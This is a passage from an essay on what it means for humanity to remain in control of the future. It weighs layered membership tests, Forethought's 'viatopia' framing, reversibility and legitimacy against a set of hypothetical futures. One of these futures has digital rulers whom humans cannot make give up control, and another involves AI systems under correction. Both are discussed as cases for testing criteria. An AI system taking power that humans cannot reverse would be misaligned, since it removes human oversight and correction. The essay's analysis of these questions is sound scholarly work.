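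A layered test also becomes long quickly. Six membership rules and three sufficiency rules give 18 verdicts for each future, or 108 for all six futures, and varying how votes count would add more. A shorter version could report verdicts for only three populations, such as biological people alive now, those people together with later generations and uploads, and every moral agent. It would be easier to read but would hide some disagreements, such as whether permanent rules wrong the people born under them.

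### Dropping the word "human"

The third repair is to stop defining humanity and ask instead whether an arrangement is legitimate, or whether people can reverse it. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) supports something like this. It defines "viatopia" as a stage society passes through on the way to one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still see that a good education will keep her options open.

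The essay contrasts this with utopianism, which aims at a fixed ideal, and with solving urgent problems one at a time. It proposes some things a society would want whatever its destination, including material abundance, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It also favours keeping many different futures possible and organising debate so that better arguments win over time. Forethought presents the list as provisional.

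This approach has advantages. It doesn't treat a change of species as a disaster, but it still counts rule by a human dictator who closes off other options as bad. It also suits people who don't know whether digital minds deserve a vote, because it lets them leave that question open.

But something is reversible only if somebody can reverse it. The second future fails for everyone, because nobody can undo its rules. The third is reversible if the enhanced group counts, because its members could give up power at any time, but nobody else could reverse it. The digital rulers of the fifth future could hand control back, but the humans could not make them. We therefore can't clearly judge whether the third and fifth futures are reversible without specifying who must be able to change course.

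Legitimacy has the same difficulty. A government might be legitimate if the people it rules have accepted it and can challenge its decisions. Whether the first future meets that condition depends on whether the AI systems under correction count among those ruled. Democratic theorists would recognise this as the boundary problem again, so removing the word "human" hasn't solved it.

Reversibility can also conflict with security. Forethought wants the structures that keep options open to be hard to overturn. That is reasonable, since a society that a demagogue could dismantle in a year wouldn't keep its options for long. But someone has to choose which structures get this protection, and later generations will find those the hardest to change.

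A test that doesn't mention humans is worst for people who wanted human control in the first place. Digital minds could run a rich, peaceful and thoughtful society that kept many futures possible, without giving any biological human a say. That society might meet most of Forethought's conditions. Someone who signed a declaration that humanity must remain in control would have lost what they asked for, but that loss wouldn't affect the result of the test.
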